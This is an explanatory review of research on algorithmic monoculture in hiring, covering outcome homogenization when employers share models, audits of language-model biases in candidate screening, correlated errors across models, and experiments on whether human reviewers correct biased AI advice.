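In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) examined the effect on applicants. They define outcome homogenization as the extent to which the same individuals or groups get a bad outcome from every decision-maker they deal with. To measure it, they divide the observed rate of failing everywhere by the rate expected if failures were independent. A ratio of 1 means that people fail everywhere no more often than independence would predict. For the three employers with a shared model, the ratio is 40/6.4, or 6.25.

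Institutions can use similar models without using the same one. Bommasani and colleagues' component-sharing hypothesis is that outcomes become more homogeneous when systems share components, such as training data or an underlying model.

One set of experiments tested the effect of sharing training data, using German credit records, US census responses and records of law students. In each experiment, several models learned to predict different things about the same people, such as whether they had a job and whether they had health insurance. In one version all the models learned from the same sample of people, and in the other each learned from a separate sample of the same population. Using the same sample generally made outcomes more homogeneous, though there were exceptions and the difference shrank as the samples grew. Error rates were almost identical in the two versions, so checking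 each model's accuracy would not have revealed the difference in homogeneity.

In the census data, homogenization was clearly higher for individuals than for racial groups, where it stayed close to 1. An audit that compares only group averages can therefore miss people every model gets wrong.

The results for foundation models, which are large general models that developers adapt to many tasks, were mixed. Bommasani and colleagues trained models to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Contrary to the hypothesis, models built on CLIP, a foundation model for images, gave less homogeneous outcomes than models trained from scratch. They suggest that the models trained from scratch all picked up quirks of the one small dataset, while CLIP's much broader training protected against this.

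For both images and text, outcomes were more homogeneous when developers trained only a simple classifier on top of an unchanged foundation model than when they retrained the whole model. But a method that left 99.92% of a language model's parameters unchanged led to about the same homogenization as retraining all of them, so the share of parameters that models have in common is a poor predictor of how homogeneous outcomes will be.

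These experiments support the hypothesis for shared data but leave it open for shared foundation models. In the experiments, a failure was a wrong prediction and the models did different tasks, so they only loosely resemble several employers rejecting the same applicant. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues later found homogeneous outcomes in commercial systems (*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, 2023), but they treat shared components as only one of several possible explanations. Another is that some cases are hard for everyone, including human experts.

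### The baseline of independence

Real employers don't all reject the same share of applicants. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, therefore use a more general comparison, the baseline of independence. Suppose a person applies to k positions, which accept shares s₁, s₂, …, sₖ of their applicants. If the decisions are independent, the number of acceptances follows a Poisson-binomial distribution, which describes the number of successes in independent trials with different chances:

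P(t acceptances) = Σ ∏(j in A) sⱼ × ∏(j not in A) (1 − sⱼ)

The sum runs over every set A of t positions. Systemic rejection is the case t = 0, for which the formula reduces to

P(0) = (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) … (1 − sₖ)

If three positions accept 60%, 50% and 30% of applicants, the baseline for systemic rejection is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 14%. The baselines for exactly one, two and three acceptances are 41%, 36% and 9%. If three strangers were chosen at random from the applicants and each was considered for a different position, all three would be rejected 14% of the time.

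A rate above the baseline shows that decisions are correlated, but a shared model isn't the only possible cause. Suppose half of all applicants are well qualified, and each of three employers rejects 20% of these and 60% of the rest. Each employer then rejects 40% overall. Even if the employers share only some ability to recognise qualifications, 11.2% of applicants are rejected by all three, well above the baseline of 6.4%. The same caution applies to Bommasani and colleagues' finding that systemic rejection exceeded the baseline among real applicants screened by one vendor's models.

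### When the number of jobs is fixed

The contrast between 6.4% and 40% assumes that employers keep the same rejection rate whether or not they share a model. If they have jobs for only 60% of the applicants, they can't hire the 93.6% who would pass at least one independent screening. Each employer would have to tighten its cut-off until it accepted about 26% of applicants, and 40% would then be rejected by every employer, as with the shared model.

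*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a large job market. Each applicant has a true value, which firms estimate with some error. The error is the same at every firm if they share a model, and drawn separately at each firm if they don't. Firms make offers to everyone whose estimated value is above a cut-off, and applicants take the offer they like best. Since the number of jobs is fixed, a shared model changes who goes without a job but not how many do.

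The shared model is worse for firms. When firms' errors are independent, an applicant gets a job if the highest of their scores clears the cut-off. With many firms, luck raises everyone's highest score by roughly the same amount, so hiring depends on applicants' true value, even if each firm's judgment is poor. With a shared score, the errors stay the same however many firms use it.

This result depends on very large errors being rare. In a follow-up, *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets* (2024), Peng and Garg showed that the result reverses when such errors are common enough. The highest score then mostly reflects one firm's extreme overestimate, and in a very large market independent hiring becomes no better than a lottery.

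Applicants gain on average from the shared model, in that more of them get the job they want most. Someone who clears the cut-off at one firm clears it at all of them and can pick their favourite. But the shared model hurts some strong applicants, who would almost certainly find a job among many independent firms but can be left with none after one unlucky score.

The shared model also removes the advantage of sending out many applications, because each one would receive the same score. Under independent evaluation, people who can afford to send more applications have an advantage. In US college admissions, applicants who sent 15 or more applications through the Common App, a shared application system, were 2.5 times as likely as others to have attended a private high school. Peng and Garg say their results don't address racial or socioeconomic bias that a shared model might spread.

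### The case for a shared model

Employers can gain from sharing a model if it is much more accurate than the judgments it replaces, even though their decisions are no longer independent. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination is easier to detect and remove when outcomes follow directly from one ranking than when they depend on the combination of many rankings and the order in which firms hire. A shared model can also be quicker to fix, since one correction reaches every user. In financial markets, however, it can make many firms trade the same way at once.

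Raghavan also co-wrote the hiring model in which sharing hurts both firms, so he knows the drawbacks of sharing. The defence's central proposal is an ensemble, a single model that combines the scores of many. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms that shared the average of all their separate scores hired better people than firms that each used their own score. Firms that shared one ordinary score did worst. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge a practical obstacle. Someone has to keep producing the separate judgments, and firms that buy a model to save on recruiters may not want to pay for them.

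Hedden and Raghavan think perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture is that it can hinder learning. Firms see only how the people they hire perform, so they may never correct a shared estimate that underrates a candidate, whereas with separate estimates one firm may hire that candidate and find out. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, in a simple setting where people always choose what currently looks best, sharing all information makes it more likely that a group never identifies the better of two options. The problem is milder in hiring, because firms can't all hire the same person and have to try others. In the paper's hiring simulations, separate estimates still did better than one shared estimate of the same quality, but pooling all the initial information did better than either.

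### Two separate objections

The efficiency objection to firms sharing a model is that they overlook good candidates, which lowers the total value of their hires. A sufficiently accurate model would remove this problem. The moral objection concerns people whom every firm rejects, and high average accuracy does not resolve it.

Bommasani and colleagues base the moral objection on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's argument that people in a just society relate to one another as equals. On their account, the harm rises sharply when a person's last option disappears, because exclusion from all work, credit or education takes away the ability to take part in society as an equal. Being refused one job or loan does not in itself do this, since other options remain. The philosopher Kathleen Creel, a co-author of that paper, argues elsewhere that people excluded in this way could reasonably reject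 the system if a cheap alternative would exclude fewer people. She proposes that firms add some randomness to their screening.

Hedden and Raghavan reply that with a fixed number of jobs, no alternative to a shared model leaves fewer people jobless, and that passing a first screening is worth little to someone who doesn't then get the job. They also dispute that a shared model is more likely to shut out a whole group. If every available model ranks some group at the very bottom, sharing one guarantees that a group is shut out. If no available model is that biased, sharing one guarantees that no group is shut out, while a mixture of models could still leave a whole group without jobs by chance.

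The reply answers the claim that sharing must leave more people without work, but it is weaker against a complaint about why people are excluded. A person whom ten employers reject because of the same faulty score has had only one chance, while a person they reject for ten different reasons has had ten. An ensemble would make such faults rarer, but every employer would still reject the people it misjudged. Randomness gives misjudged people another chance but makes each firm's choices somewhat less accurate.

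The reply also doesn't apply to decisions without a fixed number of places. Banks that screen customers for fraud could clear every honest one. If they all use one model and it wrongly flags a customer, that customer may be unable to open an account anywhere, and nobody else gets an account as a result.

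## Tests of whether different language models share the same biases

Employers who use language models from different suppliers avoid the harms of a shared model only if those models make different mistakes. Researchers can check this by giving the same job applications to many models and comparing their decisions.

### Correspondence tests

The usual method is the correspondence test, which comes from labour economics. Researchers send employers fictitious applications that differ only in a signal of race, sex or age, such as a name or a graduation year, and compare how often the employers respond. In the largest such experiment, published in 2022, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies. Distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points.

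Researchers test a language model by giving it a job advert and an application in a prompt and asking for a decision. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models 24,024 matched pairs of applications. Only pairs in which the two applications got different answers contribute to the gap in acceptance rates. GPT-3.5, a 2023 model, accepted only the applicant with the white-sounding name in 953 pairs and only the one with the Black-sounding name in 443. The gap is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.1 percentage points, which is similar to the gap among human employers.

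### Ten models, the same candidates

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten freely downloadable models from ten developers, including Google, IBM, Nvidia and Alibaba. It used both the base version of each model, which has only learned to continue text, and the post-trained version, which has been trained further to be an assistant that follows instructions.

Each prompt described a vacancy and two candidates, and asked which one to interview. The researchers generated ten prompts for each of 76 occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree, using data on real vacancies and online career profiles. One candidate appeared in eight versions, which varied race (Black or white), sex (male or female) and age (35 or under, or 45 or over). Names signalled race and sex, and the graduation year signalled age. The other candidate stayed the same. Each model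 answered every version 20 times, with each candidate listed first half the time, for a total of 121,600 answers per model.

Base models chose older candidates 2.1 percentage points less often than younger ones, and post-training widened the gap by another 3.6 points. Eight of the ten models shifted against older candidates after post-training, and IBM's Granite 4 went from no age gap to one of 10 points. Post-training also shifted choices towards Black candidates by 1.5 points and towards women by 1.1 points, but one or two unusual models accounted for much of these shifts.

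Bone and colleagues counted a candidate as systemically rejected if at least nine of the ten models chose them in fewer than half of their answers. Post-training raised the rate of systemic rejection from 5.6% to 17.3%. Across the eight groups, the rate ranged from 2.9% to 8.3% with base models and from 12.2% to 21.7% with post-trained ones. With post-trained models, the older groups averaged 20.1% and the younger ones 14.5%. The gap between the most and least rejected groups grew from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points, but the ratio of their rates fell from 2.9 to 1.8.

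A forced choice between two candidates always rejects one of them. Ten models that always made the same choices would therefore all reject the same candidates, about half of the total, even if every choice was right. Employers also have little reason to screen applicants with a base model, so the rise from 5.6% shows an effect of post-training, not a change that real applicants have experienced.

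### Separating shared bias from shared judgment

Suppose one model chooses a candidate 80% of the time when the candidate is young and 70% when the candidate is old, while another model chooses the same candidate 60% and 50% of the time. Both models have the same 10-point age bias, but they differ in how often they choose the candidate overall, averaging 75% and 55%.

Bone and colleagues used the same logic. To measure shared bias, they subtracted each model's rate of choosing the young white man from its rates for the other versions of that candidate, then checked whether the differences followed similar patterns across models. To measure other agreement, they averaged each model's rates over all eight versions, which removes the effect of identity, and compared these averages across models. Post-training raised the average correlation between two models' biases by 0.09 and the correlation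 between their averages by 0.38, so most of the new agreement was about the candidates' other characteristics.

The researchers attribute the added agreement mainly to better judgment. The match between a candidate's job title, degree and skills and the vacancy explained 9.3% of the variation in base models' choices and 16.5% in post-trained models' choices. Identity explained about 1.5% in both. But the researchers measured the match by similarity of wording, and nobody knows which candidate would have done the job better. Some of the added agreement may therefore be shared error unrelated to race, sex or age.

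Olmo 3's developer publishes versions from several stages of training, which makes it possible to see where the model's age bias arose. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, nearly doubled the age gap, from 5.1 points in the base model to 10.1. It also brought the largest improvement in matching candidates to vacancies. The gap then fell slightly, to 9.4 points after training on preferences between answers and 9.3 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The other nine models may have acquired their age bias differently.

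When the researchers asked the models to rate a single applicant from 1 to 10, post-training again moved the models against older people, by 0.075 points. Systemic rejection now ranged from 47% to 55% across groups, compared with less than 1% in base models. The rate of systemic rejection evidently depends a great deal on how researchers ask the question, but older applicants were at a disadvantage both times.

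The experiment probably overstates how much real employers would agree. Every model received the same prompt and short profile, whereas employers write their own requirements and read full résumés. The models were also small enough to run on one graphics processor, and no real employer took part.

### When two models are both wrong

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, so that agreement on correct answers wouldn't count. Among 71 models answering questions with four options, the pair gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among another 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random picking is an easy baseline to exceed, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people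 as well as to models.

Models agreed more if they came from the same company, had the same underlying architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more, even after the researchers accounted for these similarities. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

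They also had 20 models score how well résumés fitted job descriptions and compared the scores with human ratings. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the deviations from the human ratings correlated at about 0.65. This is probably an overestimate, since any mistake by the human rater appears as the same error in every model.

Later studies also find strong correlations. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula for the effective number of judges, three such forecasters are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Correlations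 among human forecasters are usually 0.1 to 0.3, according to earlier research on different questions.

Using models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen, helps less than one might expect. If two models each accept a share p of false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept the same false claim with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two models each err on 20% of cases and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both err on the same case 9.8% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Halving each model's error rate reduces it to 4.2%, even if the correlation stays at 0.36. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured the same drop in correlation when they paired open models from different families. Shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the models' judgments,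 and rose slightly with another. For an employer who adds a second model as a check, its accuracy should therefore matter more than who made it.

### A simulated labour market

Kim and colleagues used the résumé scores to simulate 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms ranked applicants independently, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. With one shared model, 75% would get none. When each firm picked one of the 20 models at random, about 20% got none. Using different models therefore removed most of the systemic rejection, but the rate was still far above 0.3%. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

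The researchers also simulated 30 firms with one vacancy each and 60 applicants. As Peng and Garg's theory predicts, the applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all firms shared a model. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chances under a shared model, but raised them sevenfold when firms ranked people at random. The firms hired the strongest applicants when they used the latest model from each company, because the benefit of those models' accuracy outweighed the harm from their similar errors.

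### Amplifier or mirror

Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, argue that models amplify human bias and that many biases grow with each generation of models. They also argue that post-training teaches models to give unbiased answers to direct questions but leaves hidden associations in place. In one experiment they cite, several models assigned speakers of African American English to lower-status jobs than speakers of standard English who said the same things.

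Their article is a commentary on other people's research. It cites five studies as evidence of amplification, covering dialect, faces, cognitive dissonance, moral decisions and image generators. Only some of them concern bias against groups, and the five offer little direct evidence about hiring. The article discloses that Lehr owns shares in Cangrade, a company that works on removing bias from machine learning models.

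A more direct comparison comes from Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions*. They had 20 post-trained models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, choose between candidates in 177 occupations, and set the results beside 169 correspondence experiments with human employers:

| Equally qualified candidates | Human employers' positive responses | Selection by language models |
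|---|---|---|
| Black compared with white | 32% fewer | 9% more |
| Women compared with men | 4% more | 13% more |
| Disabled compared with non-disabled | 41% fewer | 6% fewer |

By these figures, models amplify the advantage of women, reverse the racial gap and greatly reduce the penalty for disability. The human figures vary between experiments; in Kline, Rose and Walters's data, Black applicants received only about 9% fewer responses. The tests also differed in that the résumés given to the models stated race, sex and disability outright, which may draw more careful answers than a name or dialect does.

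Wang and colleagues also compared ten post-trained models with their base versions. Post-training raised the advantages of female and Black candidates by about 400% and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. But base models barely responded to anything in the résumés, and post-training also raised the weight on qualifications by 235% to 352%. The disability penalty therefore shrank relative to the weight on qualifications.

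The comparison leaves out age. The post-trained models that Bone and colleagues tested had an average age gap of 5.7 points, which means they selected older candidates about 11% less often than younger ones if younger candidates win about half the time. A meta-analysis of correspondence experiments found that human employers discriminate against older people at least as severely as they do against ethnic minorities. The models may therefore be less biased than employers on age too, but their bias is more worrying if every employer's model shares it. Bommasani and colleagues found that the human employers in the 83,000-application experiment rejected the same people about as often as they would have if they had decided independently.

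In tests that use names, Gao and colleagues found a significant advantage for white-sounding names only in GPT-3.5. All 13 later models showed either no significant gap or an advantage of up to 3 points for Black-sounding names. These results don't fit the claim that bias grows with each generation.

Results can differ for other outputs, such as salary estimates. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates, by an average of 1% to 2.8%. Part of the gap came from wording, because the researchers had used terms such as "technical lead" for the men and "people manager" for the women. With identical wording, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as ordinary recruiters,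 but in only one of four acting as senior experts.

Tests that change only names can also miss bias against the way people express themselves. *Invisible Filters* (Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the gender, caste or region suggested by a name had no significant effect on scores for Indian job interviews. But GPT-4o and Gemini gave anonymised Indian interviews lower scores than British ones. The Indian participants were students aged 18 to 23, while the British group was older on average and had English as a first language, so real differences in interview skill may explain part of the gap.

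### Newer commercial models

The most recent commercial models in these audits show little bias based on people's names. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two open models on hiring, lending and medical triage. The models rated applicants, accepted or refused them, and ranked them in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between ethnic or gender groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The hiring results rule out an average penalty for Black applicants of more than about 0.05 places in the rankings. The lending and triage results are less precise.

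When asked what a request was for, models described 89% of the obvious tests as checks for bias, but only 2% of those in which the applicants' qualifications also varied, so the rankings from these disguised tests are better evidence. In them, being listed first helped an applicant at least as much as any demographic difference. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) likewise found little or no bias by name in four models, including for Indian surnames linked to caste, but the order of two résumés affected which one the models chose. Order bias affects an applicant the same way at different employers only if those employers sort applications the same way, such as alphabetically.

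Some newer models still favour particular groups. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better-qualified candidate in 96% of pairs. But when two candidates were equally qualified, models often chose one even though they could decline. For some jobs, such as software engineering, some models favoured Black candidates and women.

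None of these tests of newer commercial models varied age, the characteristic on which Bone and colleagues found the most consistent bias. The tests also didn't measure how often the models reject the same applicants. Some evidence suggests that recent models share less obvious errors. In *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (2026), GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Chinese models ranked simulated patients by priority. The models relied too much on information linked to group membership when it predicted nothing, and adjusted too little when it became predictive. Removing names from applications would not correct such errors.

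## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch biased advice

The usual remedy for biased recommendations is to have a person check each one. In one survey, 80% of organisations that use AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review, according to the researcher Kyra Wilson in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). The case against unsupervised deployment depends on how much this review reduces bias.

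A reviewer catches bias only by rejecting biased advice more often than sound advice. Two opposite tendencies make this harder. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other information contradicts it. It can lead them to act on a wrong suggestion, or to overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Algorithm aversion is people's tendency to disregard a machine even when its judgment is better than theirs.

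### Professionals who mostly ignored the advice

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. Each applicant solved as many sums as possible in five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay in a game played for real money.

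The researchers then trained two kinds of system to predict how applicants would perform. The generic system used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The fair system left out gender and nationality.

Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times, either unaided or with grades from one of the systems. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers told those who saw the generic system's grades that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

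Participants followed the two systems equally often, but neither very often. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They also rated the two systems as about equally fair.

The advice still affected whom participants chose. Without it, they favoured women. With advice from the fair system they favoured neither gender, and with advice from the generic system they favoured men. The generic system also biased choices against Italians. Participants' own preferences for a gender or nationality affected their choices as much with advice as without it.

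The Joint Research Centre has summarised this result in two ways that seem to conflict but are both true. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reported that they were just as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. Advice that moves a choice from 50% to 55% has little effect on any one decision, but the generic system leaned the same way across many pairs. If a system always recommended the man over the woman and people followed it 55% of the time, they would choose the man 55% of the time and the woman 45%, a gap of 10 points.

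Oversight therefore didn't prevent discrimination, but the generic system would almost certainly have discriminated more if it had made the decisions alone. Participants reduced the effect of its bias by ignoring most of its advice, but they ignored the fair system's advice just as much. This lowered their returns in the lending task. Participants with the generic system got back 110 points on average from a loan of 100, and would have got 120 by following every recommendation. With the fair system they got 107 and would have got 115. The benefit of following every recommendation may be overstated, because the researchers had no separate data on which to test the systems.

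Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, not automation bias, in their conference paper on the experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They also interviewed 13 of the professionals, who saw their role as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. Reviewers with that attitude are unlikely to resist a bias that seems to serve the employer's interests.

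### Choices that copied the advice

People followed advice much more closely in a hiring experiment at the University of Washington. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 US residents recruited online. Each decision involved five male candidates for one of 16 occupations. Two were white, two were from one other group (Asian, Black or Hispanic), and the fifth was an unqualified candidate included to disguise the study's purpose.

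Participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates, one of whom was unqualified. The other four had similar work histories and were split evenly between two racial groups, so anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other. Participants first chose without advice, then with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased advice in random order. The researchers simulated the advice, basing the moderate level on biases they had measured in three language models. Severely biased advice recommended both qualified candidates from one group and neither from the other.

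The table shows the estimated chance that a participant chose more white candidates than others:

| Advice | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderate bias for the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Severe bias for the other group | 9% | 14% |

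When the advice was moderately biased, participants favoured white candidates about as often as the advice did. When it was severely biased, they went against it in 9% to 15% of cases. Their choices differed significantly from simply copying the advice, but most of the bias remained.

Participants in this experiment had little time and chose between equally qualified candidates, so they lost nothing by using the advice as a tiebreaker. The experiment shows that biased advice can decide close cases, but not that reviewers would pass over a clearly better candidate. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, by contrast, the applicants differed visibly in education, income and interview score, and participants knew that the generic system used gender and nationality. The two experiments also measured agreement differently and recruited different kinds of people, so it isn't clear why the advice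 had so much more influence in one than in the other.

Participants seem to have resisted bias mainly when they recognised it. Those who called the advice unimportant changed their choices by only 4 points on average when severe bias matched common stereotypes, such as white candidates for high-status jobs, but by 49 points when equally severe bias went against those stereotypes. This analysis was exploratory, but Wilson and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment with German and Turkish candidates in which people relied less on advice once they noticed its bias. Reviewers who depend on recognising a stereotype are unlikely to catch a model that favours whichever applicant comes first, a bias that audits have found in recent language models.

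Wilson and colleagues also examined whether taking an implicit association test before choosing candidates changed people's choices. Employers often use such tests in bias training. This one used the speed at which people sorted words and pictures to gauge how strongly they associated racial groups with high or low status. Participants who took the test first were up to 13 percentage points more likely than those who took it afterwards to make choices that went against stereotypes, such as favouring Black candidates for high-status jobs.

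This is weak evidence that the test protects people from biased advice. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. The effect also didn't differ significantly between kinds of advice. The test may therefore have weakened participants' own stereotypes without making them more resistant to the machine's advice.

### Reviewers who learn the bias

One possible safeguard is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the machine's. Glickman and Sharot (2024) found in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* that recording a judgment first doesn't keep it independent if reviewers have seen the machine's earlier answers.

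In their first experiment, 50 people looked briefly at sets of 12 faces and judged whether each set was more happy or more sad. They called 53% of the sets sad, although the true share was half. An image-recognition model trained on their answers called 65% sad. The researchers traced this amplification to noise in the answers. When they trained the model on labels that were correct apart from a 3-point bias toward sad, it reproduced that bias without amplifying it, but when they used random labels with the same bias, it called every set sad, the more common label.

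Another 50 people then judged 300 sets with the biased model. For each set they gave an initial answer, saw the model's, and could then change theirs. When the model's answer differed, they switched 33% of the time. Their initial answers also drifted, from 50% sad before they worked with the model to 61% sad by the last block of trials.

People who instead saw other people's answers showed no such drift. Another group saw the model's answers but believed they came from a person, and ended at 55%. Both the consistency of the model's answers and the belief that they came from an AI therefore seem to have contributed to the drift.

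In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. After working with an algorithm that overestimated the figure by 25 percentage points on average, they overestimated it by 2.7 points themselves, up from 0.6 at the start. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The biased and accurate algorithms had equally large effects, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

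The researchers also tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% of the results showed white men. They asked 100 participants to pick the person most likely to be a financial manager from six photographs of men and women of different races. Participants chose a white man 32% of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38% of the time afterwards. A comparison group that saw abstract patterns showed no significant change.

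In all three experiments, the bias carried over to new judgments in the same session, but Glickman and Sharot leave open how long it lasts. If it persists at work, reviewers' corrections would be less useful as independent data for retraining a model.

### Recruiters who corrected a recommender

Professional recruiters in Denmark made a recommender system's selections of job candidates more balanced. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied 58,765 vacancies over 27 months at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, the system listed 100 candidates from a database of over 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could check the list and then search for more candidates, or skip it and do their own search. They then decided whom to contact about the job.

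The researchers divided the rate at which women in the database were selected by the rate for men, so 1 means parity:

| Candidates selected | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| Top of the recommender's list, without review | 0.70 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Contacted by recruiters who checked the list | 0.85 |
| – of these, found on the list | 0.79 |
| – of these, found by searching afterwards | 0.88 |

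For the vacancies where recruiters checked the list, the ratio was 0.71 at the top of the list and 0.79 among the people they contacted from it. Because both figures cover the same vacancies, they are fairly good evidence that the recruiters reduced the recommender's gender gap.

Kaya and Bogers also conclude that recruiters and the recommender together produced fairer results than recruiters alone. The evidence is weaker here because recruiters chose which lists to check. The ratio at the top of the list was 0.70 across all vacancies and 0.71 where recruiters checked it, which implies about 0.68 where they skipped it. The skipped vacancies therefore leaned further towards men before recruiters did anything. That gap of about 0.03 is nearly as large as the difference between 0.81 and 0.85 attributed to the combination.

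A ratio below 1 also doesn't prove bias. The researchers compared candidates with everyone in the database, not just with people qualified for the job, and men are more likely to be qualified for some jobs.

The recruiters made these corrections while Jobindex hid candidates' names, photographs and gender from them. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the recommender may have learned its bias from older decisions, made when recruiters could still see names and photographs. If so, hiding this information may have helped the recruiters avoid repeating the bias. The researchers also suggest that the recruiters may have been aiming for diversity, perhaps subconsciously, though that would have been difficult unless the CVs revealed gender in other ways.

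The recruiters chose from many candidates rather than approving or rejecting a single suggestion. They viewed an average of 106 CVs per vacancy, could open any of them for more detail, and contacted about 23 people. They could also use their own search tool to find people the recommender had missed. The greater gender balance did not visibly reduce candidates' interest. Vacancies with a higher ratio of women to men received slightly more positive replies, though the relationship was very weak.

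### Workload, time pressure and rare errors

At Jobindex, gender balance improved with each stage of scrutiny. When recruiters checked the list, the ratio was 0.73 for candidates whose summaries they viewed, 0.78 for those whose CVs they opened and 0.85 for those they contacted. The ratio also varied widely from month to month. Recruiters are told to spend less time on each vacancy in busy periods, which Kaya and Bogers consider a plausible explanation. But they did not compare the ratio with workload directly, and the University of Washington experiment gave everyone the same four minutes, so neither study shows how much extra time would help.

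The evidence on workload is clearer in older research. In a 2010 review of experiments with automated systems, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that people monitor automation less carefully when other tasks compete for their attention. Both experts and beginners did this. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU institutions' privacy regulator, also names stress, overload and poorly designed interfaces as reasons why reviewers fail to step in, according to Fox Rothschild's *12 myths about automated decision making systems per the EDPS* (2025). The EDPS list is expert guidance, not an experimental result.

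More accurate models can also make reviewers less careful. Kaya and Bogers describe an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced recruiters when they had higher-quality AI. Dell'Acqua called this "falling asleep at the wheel".

Rare errors are hard to correct even for an attentive reviewer. Let b be the share of a model's recommendations that are wrong, h the share of those that the reviewer catches, and f the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Review reduces the total number of errors only if

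b × h > (1 − b) × f

Suppose 1% of recommendations are wrong, and a reviewer catches 80% of these but also rejects 5% of the correct ones. In 10,000 cases, the reviewer corrects 80 errors and adds 495. To reduce the total number of errors, the reviewer would have to reject fewer than about 0.8% of the correct recommendations. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. Review can still be worthwhile if the model's errors are much more harmful than the reviewer's, or if a rejected recommendation only triggers a second look.

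A low overall error rate can also hide severe bias. If all 100 errors affect a group that makes up 5% of the 10,000 applicants, the model misjudges one in five people in that group. A reviewer who handles 40 files a day would see one of these errors about every two and a half days, and might well take each for an isolated mistake. Comparing total outcomes by group would make the pattern much easier to find.

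### Which kinds of review have support

Improving the advice is the best-supported way to improve decisions that humans review. In the laboratory experiments, participants given neutral advice did not significantly favour either racial group, the fair system removed a gender preference, and the accurate algorithm improved people's own estimates. None of the experiments found a similarly reliable way to make people resist biased advice.

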